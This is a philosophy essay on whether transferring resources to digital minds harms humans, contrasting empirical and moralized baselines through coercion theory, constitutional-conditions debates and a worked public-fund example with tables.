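# When does giving resources to digital minds harm humans? Empirical and moralized baselines

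## The question, the basic terms and an example with numbers

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally in their own right. If such minds come to exist, they will use resources that humans also use, such as electricity and public money, and much of what they receive could have gone to humans instead. Critics of sharing may say that it harms humans, while defenders may reply that humans lose nothing and merely gain less than they might have. Both sides can agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether humans are harmed, because they compare the human share with different things.

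A baseline is the situation we compare with someone's actual situation to decide whether they are worse off. Some baselines are empirical, meaning they depend on facts such as what people had before, what usually happens or what a forecaster predicted. Others are moralized, meaning they depend on what people ought to have. If a pensioner's pension doubles, she is above an empirical baseline set by last year's pension. But if the pension fund owed her three times last year's amount, she is still below a moralized baseline.

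### Why digital minds could have strong claims

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) posed the problem in its current form. It starts from the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. The monster gains so much more from any sacrifice than others lose that utilitarians seem bound to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom find the name insulting and instead use "super-beneficiary" for a being that derives far more well-being from a unit of resources than a human does. This efficiency would give it a very strong claim to resources even if its moral status were only equal to ours.

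They list nine ways in which digital minds might reach that point. The most ordinary is a low cost of living. In their hypothetical example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. Another is speed, since a digital mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year. It could also keep turning money into more life by paying for more hardware, which humans mostly can't do.

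Boredom and tolerance also limit human pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could leave out boredom, tolerance and this imbalance. An engineer could also give a mind preferences that take no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Whether a mind with such preferences is doing well depends on one's theory of well-being, but the point about living costs holds on almost any theory.

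Fast copying, the first item on their list, differs in kind from the others. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this item conflates one individual outweighing a human with a crowd outweighing humans collectively. The objection seems right, and it matters when dividing a budget. A billion copies may together have an enormous claim even if no single copy gets more out of a unit of resources than a human does. Someone who believes in equal shares per head would accept the crowd's larger claim but give an efficient individual nothing extra.

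Shulman and Bostrom also argue that the problem remains if we reject utilitarianism. Even if nobody violates anybody's rights, digital minds could have stronger claims to state aid or natural resources, which would reduce the amount that humans can defensibly claim. They describe human interests as "adversely affected" in that case. But if humans receive exactly that reduced amount, it isn't obvious whether to call this harm, because they have everything they are owed but less than they would have had in a world without digital minds.

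### How far off this is

Shiller (2026) acknowledges in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that digital minds remain largely hypothetical. Shiller, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, avoids the question of consciousness by forecasting how many AI systems will display enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. On that loose definition, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. These figures estimate how many systems will look like candidates for moral concern, not how many will have any welfare.

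Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind more strictly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median probabilities were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 20% that one would exist by 2030 and 50% that one would exist by 2050.

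The respondents were mostly doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and then to estimate what share of all digital welfare, ten years later, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5%, but a minority expected much more, which raised the mean to 23.1%. Some doubters thought such minds would be too hard to engineer within ten years or saw no commercial reason to build them. Others questioned whether "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything.

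Caviola and Saad warn that their recruiting probably favoured people who already took digital minds seriously. Their question was also about capacity for welfare, while Shulman and Bostrom's definition is about how efficiently a mind turns resources into welfare. A mind with an ordinary human capacity for welfare that uses a hundredth of the resources a human does is a super-beneficiary for Shulman and Bostrom, but the survey question doesn't cover it. The respondents' median estimate was that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. So the number of digital minds could create the sharing problem even if the doubters are right about individual minds with very large capacities.

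### What hangs on the word "harm"

You fail to benefit someone when you don't give them a gain you could have given them, but also don't make them worse off than the baseline. Most people find that much easier to excuse than harming. *Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, a chapter on the duties of moral agents towards sentient beings, includes the rule that a greater benefit to others is not enough to justify harming a being with rights. This kind of rule is a constraint against harming.

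A super-beneficiary by definition gets more from a unit of resources than a human does, so it would gain more than humans lose from nearly any transfer to it. If no constraint applies, this is a strong reason to make the transfer. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian would find it decisive and give everything to the super-beneficiaries, and that humanity might perish once it was no longer useful. But if the transfer harms humans and a constraint applies, the larger gain is not enough to justify it. How well humans are protected therefore depends largely on whether getting a smaller share counts as harm.

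The meaning of "harm" also matters when deciding whether to create such beings at all. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if we have duties only to people who already exist, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people. We can't check whether it would harm them until someone specifies what their situation should be compared with.

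The constraint affects how much justification a person needs for causing a shortfall, not how bad the shortfall is. Someone who is 30 units short is 30 units short whether we call that a harm or a missed benefit. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, held a similar view about doing harm and allowing it. He thought that doing harm is not intrinsically worse, and that the two differ in what it takes to justify them. His distinction is related to the one used here but not identical, since a person who lets a child drown allows a harm and does not merely fail to provide a benefit.

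Not everyone gives harm this special weight. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, reports the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view that avoiding harm appears to take priority over providing a benefit when all else is equal, but suspects that we may overrate harm because the worst cases come to mind first. Either way, the more events a definition counts as harms, the less plausible it is that every harm triggers a strict constraint, because a very wide definition combined with a very strict rule would forbid much of ordinary life.

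### Worse off than what?

The leading definition of harm in recent philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) discusses a version in which an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off without it. Hanna spells out the comparison in terms of possible worlds. The person's actual well-being is compared with their well-being in the closest possible world where the event does not happen, meaning the one most like the actual world. If the person is better off in that world, the event was harmful overall, and the difference in well-being is the size of the harm. The calculation does not refer to what anyone ought to have.

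The philosopher Ben Bradley illustrated the problem with a story in 2012. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. If Batman had not changed his mind, he would have given Robin the clubs and Robin would have been better off. The account therefore implies that Batman harms Robin by keeping them, even though Robin still owns everything he owned before. Justin Klocksiem defends the account but admits that this claim "seems preposterous".

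The verdict is odd because of its baseline. The counterfactual account counts Robin as harmed because it compares him with a Robin who has new clubs. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, lists a rival, the historical view, on which harm means being worse off than before. On that view Robin is unharmed. Joseph Raz, in a passage that appears in Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, held that one can harm a person by leaving him worse off than he should be. On that reading, the answer depends on whether Batman had promised Robin the clubs, which the story leaves out.

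(Some accounts try to do without any comparison. Shiffrin, as Rabenberg explains, defines harm as a condition that clashes severely enough with a person's will. But complaints about losing resources to digital minds are almost always comparative. They are complaints about having *less*.)

The counterfactual baseline can still be defended. Hanna accepts that Robin suffers a harm, though a very small one. Suppose a sick woman will die without a certain medicine, and a thief steals it from the person bringing it to her. The thief harms her, even though he only stopped a benefit from arriving. The Joker also stops a benefit from arriving, and does so only through Batman's change of mind. So if the Joker harms Robin, Hanna argues, Batman's change of mind harms him too. On this view, we resist the conclusion partly because we hesitate to say "harm" when nobody has behaved badly. That may well be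 true of some people's reaction to the golf clubs, but it doesn't explain why there is also no harm on the historical comparison, which doesn't take bad behaviour into account.

### Threats, offers and what is "normal"

The distinction between empirical and moralized baselines comes mainly from a debate about coercion, the use of threats to get people to do things. Threats are hard to distinguish from offers because both have the same form, in which one person tells another that something will happen if and only if the other acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* distinguishes them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. The proposal is a threat if that outcome leaves her worse off than the baseline, and an offer otherwise.

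An armed robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her unless she hands over her valuables. The outcome she likes less is keeping them and being hurt. Normally a person who keeps her valuables comes to no harm, so that outcome would put her below the baseline, and the robber's proposal is a threat. A salesman tells a customer that she will get a holiday if she pays and not otherwise. The outcome she likes less is having no holiday, but going without a free holiday is normal, so the salesman has made an offer. The same words can make a threat or an offer. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber in an alley, but it may be an offer from a company with a life-saving drug.

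The baseline depends on what "normally" means. Nozick, whose 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms of the debate, fixed the baseline by the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains that each of these words has a predictive sense and a moral one. "I expect the train to be late" is a forecast, while "I expect my tenant to pay the rent" is closer to a demand. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, calls the two readings the "normally expected" and the "morally required" course of events. Both give the same baseline in the robber case, since robbery is both unusual and wrong. They give different baselines when a wrong becomes routine, as in Nozick's case of a slave whose owner beats him regularly. There are more than two possible baselines, because people can make predictions in different ways and hold different moral standards.

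Sharing resources with digital minds usually involves no threat, but an ambiguity from the coercion debate still applies. The complaint that humans are getting less than they expected can mean less than was forecast or less than they are owed. People can easily prove the first and then argue as if they had proved the second.

### The fund example

In this invented example, a public fund yielded 1,000 units last year and paid 10 humans 100 units each. This year 15 digital minds work for the fund and raise its yield to 1,500 units. The published forecast for this year was 150 units for each human and nothing for the digital minds. The trustees instead pay each human 120 units and each digital mind 20.

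| | Each of 10 humans | Each of 15 digital minds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid last year | 100 | none | 1,000 |
| Forecast for this year | 150 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Paid this year | 120 | 20 | 1,500 |

Did the trustees harm the humans? Each human has 20 units more than last year but 30 fewer than forecast. Together, the ten humans have 300 units fewer than forecast, which is the amount the digital minds received.

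The counterfactual account gives a definite answer only after someone specifies which event to assess. If the event is the trustees' decision to pay the digital minds, and the trustees would otherwise have followed the forecast, each human would have had 150 without it. The decision therefore left each human 30 worse off and counts as a harm. If the event is the arrival of the digital minds, the fund would have yielded 1,000 again without their work, and each human would have had 100 on last year's pattern. The arrival therefore left each human 20 better off. Both results can be true, so a human recipient can complain about the decision and a trustee can point to the arrival without either miscalculating.

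The story leaves out several facts that might matter: whether the forecast was a promise or just a projection, whether the fund belongs to the ten humans, whether the digital minds' work gives them a claim to some of the 500 extra units (they received 300 and the humans 200), and whether the digital minds are super-beneficiaries. Someone who thinks the humans had a right to 150 units each will see a loss of 30 each, while someone who thinks they had a right to 100 each will see a gift of 20.

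## Setting the baseline by past shares, forecasts or normal practice

People who disagree about justice can still agree on an empirical baseline. One recipient of the fund may believe that humans own all of it, while another may believe that the digital minds deserve far more than 20 units each. Both can see from last year's accounts that each human received 100 units. An empirical baseline can be a past share, a forecast, what people in that position usually get, or an estimate of what they would have had without the act in question.

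An empirical baseline can also register a loss that nobody thinks is wrong. A fair tax, for example, still leaves the taxpayer with less money. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar argument from supporters of morally neutral definitions, who point out that "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces even when a police officer says it with good reason. But measuring a loss doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. Likewise, Kiener notes that the same theorists often admit they need some value judgement to explain when coercion invalidates consent.

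### What people had before

A past share is the easiest baseline to check because it requires only a date and a record of what each person had then, with no guesses about what might have happened instead. It also matches the ordinary idea of a loss, which is having something and then no longer having it.

The record has to cover prices as well as payments. Suppose digital minds bid up the price of electricity and land until the cost of living rises by 25%. A human whose payment rises from 100 units to 120 can then buy only what 96 units bought last year, so she is worse off.

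This is the historical view of harm, also called the temporal account. Most philosophers prefer the counterfactual account. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) defends the temporal comparison by distinguishing whether someone is in a harmed state from whether somebody else harmed her.

One standard counterexample to the temporal account is a doctor who gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline. The patient is worse off after the drug than before it, so the account seems to imply that the doctor harmed her. Unruh replies that the account implies only that the patient suffers harm, which is true because she is dying, and not that the doctor caused it. In another case, a doctor delays the recovery of a patient who was about to get better. She is no worse off than the day before, but Unruh answers that she is worse off than before she fell ill, and that the doctor prolongs this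 harm.

Unruh also gives a counterexample to the counterfactual account. Al breaks Tim's nose, but if Al hadn't done it, someone else would have, and Tim's nose would have been broken however else events had unfolded. No event made the difference, so the counterfactual account implies that Tim suffers no harm, even though his nose is broken. I think this is the best reason to consider past shares when resources move to digital minds.

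If every government would have made the same transfer, then by a counterfactual comparison, no single government may have made humans worse off, however far humans' shares fell. The fall still shows up when their shares are compared with past ones.

Unruh admits that the temporal account can't count a patient born with a painful condition as harmed, since she was never better off. Unruh therefore adds a second test, on which a person also suffers harm if she is badly off in absolute terms. The account would need that test to count humans born after digital minds arrive as harmed, because they have no earlier share to compare with.

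The temporal account also has difficulty with money that a person has not yet received. If a thief takes a worker's pay cheque from the post, the worker still has as much as she had yesterday, so the account does not count the theft as a loss. A defender could reply that she already had a claim to the pay, but then the baseline depends on what her employer owed her.

### What someone predicted

A forecast baseline must specify whose forecast it uses and when it was made. It improves on a past share by allowing for growth. If human incomes were expected to double but stayed flat, a comparison with last year would show no loss. People also plan around forecasts. A human who took out a loan because she expected 150 units from the fund may be unable to repay it with 120, even if 120 is more than she ever received before.

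But the result depends heavily on when the forecast is made. Before anyone thought of using digital minds, an analyst who assumed another year like the last would have forecast 100 units per human. The published forecast was 150, on the assumption that the digital minds would work and receive nothing. A forecast made the day after the trustees announced their plan would have been 120. The same payment is therefore 20 above the earliest forecast, 30 below the published one and equal to the latest.

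A similar choice arises in theories of coercion. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, theories that focus on the victim compare her situation after a threat with a baseline from before it. Applied to the fund, this rule excludes the latest forecast, which already includes the trustees' decision, but either of the other two could still be the baseline.

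Forecasts can also be wrong about what was available. Elhauge (2015), in *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings*, makes this point about contracts. Almost every customer expects a supplier to deliver until the supplier threatens not to. If that expectation were the baseline, every price increase won by such a threat would count as coerced, even when the supplier would otherwise have stopped delivering. Likewise, if a human expected 150 units and received 120, it doesn't follow that 150 was ever available.

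### What people usually get

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished several tests for setting a baseline, which the lecture handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) summarises. His statistical test uses the normal and predictable consequences of a person's present position, without the other party's intervention. His phenomenological test uses the way the person herself sees or feels the proposal. (He also had a moral test, based on what she has a right to.)

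In the handout's example, A offers to rescue B from drowning if B pays $10,000. B would otherwise drown, so on the statistical test the proposal improves B's position. The handout also uses drowning as the phenomenological baseline, presumably because B sees it as the alternative.

The two tests can give different results for the fund. The statistical test uses records of what many people in a similar position received, while the phenomenological test uses interviews. A human who read the published forecast may feel that she has lost 30 units, and her neighbour, who never saw it, may feel 20 units richer. The phenomenological test therefore explains why people can resent a payment larger than any they have had before. But it is a poor way to settle a dispute, because the two payments are identical and because trustees could remove the supposed harm by persuading everyone to expect less.

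Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline at all. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same ethics course, gives his example of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than under the usual prices, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer, not threatened them.

### What people would have had without the act

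Frankfurt's alternative is the subtraction baseline, on which we compare the outcome of the proposer's intervention with what would have happened if he had never intervened. Suppose the merchant raises the price of a loaf from 4 coins to 5. Without him, the customer would have her money and no loaf. With him, she can still keep her money, or she can buy the loaf for 5 coins. He hasn't made her worse off, so the proposal is an offer.

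Frankfurt made an exception for people in the proposer's power. Refusing to provide a benefit can be a threat if the recipient can't readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and is asked for something unfair or improper in return. His example is a drug supplier who will supply an addict only if the addict beats someone up. Dependence and need are largely matters of fact, but calling the demand unfair requires a moral judgement. The exception could matter for humans who come to depend on a public fund for their living, and Frankfurt's test would no longer be purely empirical for them.

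For the fund, the answer depends on what we subtract. As with the counterfactual account, humans are 20 units better off if we subtract the digital minds' work and 30 units worse off if we subtract only the payments to them. If we subtract the trustees, there may be no fund, so any payment to humans counts as a gain. An agent who supplies most of what people have will nearly always look generous if we subtract everything the agent does.

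Elhauge chooses a baseline by asking what the agent would actually have done if the disputed option had been unavailable. He applies this test to a US Supreme Court case about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress had threatened to take existing Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the programme. In Elhauge's reading, Congress liked expansion best, the existing programme second and no Medicaid least. Without the threat, it would have kept paying for the existing programme, so withdrawing that money would have put the states below the baseline. Withholding the new money would not have done so, because Congress would not have provided it without expansion.

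If Congress had preferred no Medicaid to the existing programme, Elhauge's baseline would have been no Medicaid, even with the same past funding for the states. His baseline therefore differs from a historical one, even if history is often good evidence of what it is.

We can also ask what would have happened if a rule had stopped the trustees from paying digital minds. Each human would have received 150 if the trustees had used the digital minds' work anyway, but 100 if the trustees had refused to use unpaid work or the digital minds had refused to do it. Minutes of the trustees' meetings might show which would have happened. Elhauge accepts that such facts can be hard to prove, but argues that "a difficult empirical question beats a vacuous standard."

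| Baseline for each human | Units | Evidence needed | Actual payment of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's payment | 100 | Accounts | 20 above |
| Published forecast | 150 | The forecast and its date | 30 below |
| No work by digital minds | 100 | An estimate of the yield without them | 20 above |

Two of these baselines are equal only because the example assumes that the fund's yield would have stayed the same. If the yield had been about to fall by a tenth, each human would have received 90 without the digital minds, and the actual payment would be 30 above that baseline.

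### Three baselines for public benefits

American constitutional lawyers have argued about the same choice for decades. A government with no duty to provide a benefit may want to attach a condition to it, such as giving up a constitutional right. Courts then have to decide whether a government that refuses the benefit to people who reject the condition is penalising them or merely declining to help them.

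Kreimer (1984), in *Allocational Sanctions*, proposed three baselines: history, equality and prediction. Suppose a town pays unemployed residents 400 a month and cuts this to 300 for those who attend political meetings. The history baseline is what the person received before the cut, which was 400. The equality baseline is what comparable people receive, which is also 400, since residents who stay at home still get the full amount. The prediction baseline is what the town would have paid if it couldn't treat people who attend meetings differently. If the town was short of money and would have cut everyone to 350, this baseline is 350, and only 50 of the 100 cut counts as a loss.

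A new applicant who attends meetings has no earlier payment, so they lose nothing relative to the historical baseline but still lose 100 relative to equality. Equality is harder to apply to digital minds than to the town's residents. We can measure what each party receives, but we also have to decide which similarities would make a human and a digital mind comparable.

Sullivan (1989), in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty*, argues that the search for a baseline fails for benefits the government is free to withhold. The US Constitution permits most redistribution and requires almost none, so there is no course of events that recipients can normally or morally expect. Her example is public insurance that covers childbirth but not abortion. It leaves poor women no worse off than they would be with no funding, but worse off than they would be with funding for all medical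 needs. The Supreme Court assumed the no-funding baseline without arguing for it.

Baker (1990), in *The Prices of Rights*, shows that the choice of baseline can decide whether the state may attach a condition to a benefit. The state always wins if the baseline is a world without the benefit, because a conditional benefit never leaves anyone with less than they would have without it, but it always loses if the baseline is the benefit without the condition. Alexander (1989), in *Understanding Constitutional Rights in a World of Optional Baselines*, considers the possibility that several arrangements are all acceptable, so that nobody has a valid constitutional complaint under any of them. In that case, moving from one arrangement to another may leave someone with less, but the Constitution doesn't single out either as the baseline.

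Others think the distinction can be kept. Simons (1989), in *Offers, Threats, and Unconstitutional Conditions*, counts a condition as a threat if refusing it leaves a citizen worse off than she would otherwise be. Elhauge agrees that the baseline should be what would otherwise happen, and criticises Kreimer for combining prediction with other baselines, which he thinks confuses the results.

Elhauge's reply to Sullivan works where there is a fact about what a government would have done. But he relies on the Constitution to determine which rights a penalty violates. A human recipient of the fund can't use that part of the argument unless some law or moral principle gives her a right to a share. Without one, predicting what would otherwise have happened can show how much she lost through the decision, but not whether she may complain.

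### When there is no normal share

Statistical baselines work best for events that happen often. An insurer can estimate how much a driver of a certain age usually claims because millions of people drive. Nobody has records of how humans usually fare when they share an economy with digital minds, so anyone who wants a "normal" share has to estimate it from a different situation.

In the fund example, the baseline depends on which existing case we compare the digital minds to. If they resemble machinery, the normal practice is for the fund's recipients to keep the whole gain, so each human's normal share is 150 units. If they resemble employees, the normal practice is to pay them. Suppose employees in similar work usually receive 60% of the extra income they produce. The digital minds would then receive 300 of the extra 500 units, leaving 1,200 for the humans, or 120 each. Each human would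 be 30 units below the normal share under the machinery comparison, but would have exactly the normal share under the employee comparison.

Both figures can come from accurate statistics. But much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether to treat digital minds as equipment or as workers, so the statistics can't provide a neutral starting point. Forecasts have a related problem, since a forecaster has to assume some policy towards digital minds before predicting what will be left for humans.

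### A baseline that sinks

A baseline set by what is normal can also fall when people's circumstances get worse. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Nozick's case of an addict who usually buys a dose for $20. If the usual supplier demands a disagreeable task as well, Nozick counts this as a threat, because it is worse than the normal deal. If the police have arrested the usual supplier and a stranger demands the task, the proposal counts as an offer, because the addict would now normally get no dose at all.

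Repeated small cuts can have the same effect. Suppose that after this year the trustees move 5 units a year from each human to the digital minds. Each year's forecast assumes that the latest change will continue.

| Year | Forecast | Payment | Gap from forecast | Change since last year | Total change from 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 115 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
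| 3 | 105 | 105 | 0 | −5 | −15 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 0 | −5 | −25 |

Only the first cut takes payments below the forecast. Forecasters expect the later cuts, so humans receive the forecast amount even as their income keeps falling. Suppose the trustees instead use last year's payment as the baseline but ignore changes of up to 5%, because payments normally vary that much. Every cut in the table is 5% or less of the previous payment, so none counts as harm. Yet after five years, each human's annual payment has fallen by 25 units, more than a fifth of the original 120.

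Without the 5% allowance, comparing each payment with the previous year's does show every loss. But someone who judges each year separately sees five losses of 5 and may think each too small to matter. A counterfactual comparison has the same problem if it removes only one year's cut at a time. To find the whole loss, we have to treat the five cuts as one policy and ask what humans would have received without any of them.

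Another remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date, but the size of the loss then depends on which baseline is chosen. Humans in year 5 are 25 units short of the 120 at the start of the series, 5 short of the 100 they received before the digital minds arrived, and 55 short of the original forecast of 150. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated, since few people would measure a loss today against incomes from a century ago.

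The philosopher Serena Olsaretti, whose view Kiener describes, uses an objective list of needs to decide when a threat leaves people unacceptably worse off. A minimum based on needs wouldn't fall each time a person's payment was cut. But if a human's needs cost 60 units a year, cutting her payment from 120 to 95 wouldn't count as harm under this standard.

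## Checking whether the expected share rests on an injustice

A forecast can be accurate because it includes the gains from a continuing wrong. If a landlord has illegally overcharged his tenants for years, a forecast of his income should include the overcharge. If a court then stops him, he ends up with less than forecast, but few people would think he has a legitimate grievance. Two cases from Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion help separate expectations like the landlord's from ones that deserve more respect.

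### The slave owner and the drug supplier

A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason related to anything the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave now performs a certain task. The slave dislikes the task but dislikes the beatings more.

The outcome he likes less is refusing and taking the beating. On the predictive baseline the owner would have beaten him anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off and the proposal is an offer. On the moral baseline nobody beats him, so refusing leaves him much worse off and the proposal is a threat. (On the morally required course of events, as Zimmerman points out, he would not even be a slave.)

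The predictive verdict is hard to accept, partly because it favours the crueller owner. His proposal counts as an offer only because he has made daily beatings normal. If an owner who had never hit anyone used the same words, he would be making a threat even on the predictive baseline.

Nozick's case of the addict counts against always using the moral baseline. The addict's usual supplier, who normally charges $20 a dose, now demands that the addict beat someone up to get one. Zimmerman supposes that morality requires the supplier not to provide drugs at all. On the moral baseline, then, an addict who refuses and goes without is no worse off than he should be, so the proposal is an offer. Nozick still counts it as a threat, because the normal deal was better.

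Zimmerman takes another case from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, which avoids the complications of drug dealing. A donor has supported a college for years without any duty to do so, and now threatens to stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman calls this a coercive threat, even if justice favours admitting more women and the donor does no wrong in asking. So a benefit can belong in the baseline even though nobody had to provide it. In the fund case, a human can therefore appeal to an expected payment without first proving that she had a right to it. Her appeal is open to challenge only if making the payment would wrong someone, as the owner's routine wrongs the slave.

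### Letting the recipient's preference decide

Nozick proposed that when the predicted and the morally required courses of events differ, the baseline should be whichever one the recipient of the proposal prefers.

| | Predicted course | Morally required course | Recipient prefers | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slave owner | A beating every day | No beating | Morally required | Threat |
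| Drug supplier | A dose for $20 | No dose | Predicted | Threat |

As Zimmerman presents it, the rule rests on the idea that people welcome offers and would rather not receive threats. The recipient's preferences already determine whether a proposal improves on her baseline, so Nozick also uses them to choose the baseline. In effect, the baseline is always the one that is better for her, so a proposal is a threat if it leaves her worse off than even one of the two.

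Gorr (1986), in *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, denies that coercion is an essentially normative concept, so he has reason to want a rule that doesn't depend on a moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on coercion, he extends Nozick's idea that preferences matter when the two baselines differ. Gorr sees no reason why they should matter less when the baselines agree, so he lets preferences determine the result in every case.

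The article objects that people can want almost anything from others. A worker might want to be paid for doing nothing, and a customer might want free electricity. If proposals were judged against what the recipient wants, an employer who proposes to fire a shirking worker would be making a coercive threat, and so would a power company that proposes to cut off a customer who won't pay. Nozick's own rule avoids this result because it lets the recipient choose only between what would normally happen and what morally should happen. Shirkers can normally expect to lose their jobs, and firing them isn't wrong, so neither option includes pay for no work.

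The fund would have the same problem. If wanting a share were enough to make it a baseline, each of the 25 recipients could claim all 1,500 units as their baseline.

### Who keeps the alternatives poor

Zimmerman thinks we can explain the slave case without a moral baseline. He holds that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that explaining the wrong by the owner's existing duty not to beat the slave leaves freedom out. He also objects that anyone who uses two baselines needs two explanations of why coercion is wrong, since robbery victims can be coerced relative to the predictive baseline alone.

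He therefore keeps the predictive baseline, accepts that the owner makes an offer, and argues that offers can coerce. An offer coerces if the recipient would strongly prefer another feasible starting point and the person making the offer actively prevents the recipient from having it. The slave would much rather be free, and the owner keeps him enslaved.

Zimmerman tests the idea with two factory owners on an island. Owner A kidnaps a worker from the mainland, where better jobs are available, and abandons him on the beach. A plans to return the next day and offer him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. Before A returns, Owner B, whose jobs are just as bad, finds the worker and makes him the same kind of proposal. Both proposals improve on starvation and both exploit the worker, but Zimmerman holds that only A's is coercive, because only A put him there. An employer can also meet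 the condition without kidnapping anyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the employer keeps a destitute person on the island by preventing anyone from building boats.

Zimmerman argues that the expense of letting people leave counts only if the employer is merely failing to provide a better alternative, not if he is actively blocking one. Freeing a slave, for example, is still feasible even if it costs the owner a great deal.

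An editor of the journal that published this account raised the hardest cases for it. A woman needs her car to earn a living. A man steals it and offers to return it if she performs a moderately disagreeable task. In a variation, she had stolen the car from him many years earlier, and he has found it, taken it back and made the same offer. He removes her from the situation she prefers both times, but in the variation he is taking back his own car. Zimmerman isn't sure whether this makes a difference, and says that some intuitions may have to give way to a good theory. Most people would probably say that it does make a difference. If they're right, then to tell whether an offer is coercive we need to know who has a right to what, as well as who is keeping whom from the situation they prefer.

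Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, agrees that the slave owner makes a coercive offer. He thinks the drug supplier has only raised his price, as Frankfurt's subtraction baseline also implies. He uses blackmail to argue against moral baselines. A blackmailer who says "pay me or I'll tell" makes a threat whether the secret is an affair, which he should keep quiet about, or a crime, which he should report. On a purely moral baseline, the second proposal wouldn't be a threat, because reporting the criminal would leave him no worse off than he should be. This is a good objection to using the moral baseline alone, but it doesn't refute Nozick's rule, at least if the blackmailer would otherwise have kept quiet. The criminal prefers that silence, so it can serve as the baseline.

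Another case from Stevens suggests that it may matter little whether a proposal is called a threat or an offer. One highwayman points a gun at a traveller and says "your money or your life". Another first announces that he is going to kill the traveller, waits a while, and then says the same words. By then the traveller expects to die, so the proposal has become an offer. Stevens sees no moral difference between the two robberies. By the same reasoning, trustees who announce that digital minds will get nothing and later give them 20 units each can't use their own announcement as evidence of generosity.

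Lyons kept both baselines. On his formula, which Zimmerman quotes, an offer is coercive if the person making it knows that the recipient is rationally reluctant to do what is asked in return, and the recipient knows either that she has a right to the benefit on easier terms or that she would have got it on easier terms if the chance to trade had not arisen. Suppose a man has owed a woman money for so long that she no longer expects it, and he offers to repay her if she does an unpleasant job for him. The offer isn't coercive when judged only by what he would otherwise have done, but it is coercive on Lyons's formula because she had a right to the money without doing the job. It is also coercive on Zimmerman's account, because the debtor is keeping her from the money.

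Lyons later compared five formulas for coercive offers. One depended entirely on rights, two depended only on what would in fact have happened, and two combined what should have happened with what would have happened. He found four of them inadequate and admitted that two odd cases threatened the fifth, his own. O'Neill, in *Which are the offers you can't refuse?*, observes that theorists in this field propose analyses of coercion and rivals promptly refute them. So it would be unwise to rest a verdict about digital minds on any one formula. But every formula has to deal with the slave case, and we can see that a routine wrong makes a poor baseline without having a complete theory of coercion.

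### The unpaid work in the forecast

The published forecast of 150 units for each human was based on the assumption that the digital minds would work for nothing. If using their work this way would wrong them, the human expectation has the same defect as the slave owner's routine, because the forecast comes true only if the digital minds are wronged.

The humans may have had no part in setting the terms, so they are more like the owner's daughter than the owner. She has never hit anyone, but she expects an allowance from what the slaves produce. If her father starts paying them wages, her allowance falls. She may have made plans in good faith, and the change may cause her real difficulty. But she can't use the old allowance to show that the wages harm her in a way that counts against paying them, because part of that allowance was money the slaves should have been paid.

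This comparison holds only if the digital minds have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, and also have a claim to pay. Moral status alone doesn't establish a claim to pay. A carthorse can suffer, so its owner owes it food and rest, but hardly anyone thinks he owes it wages.

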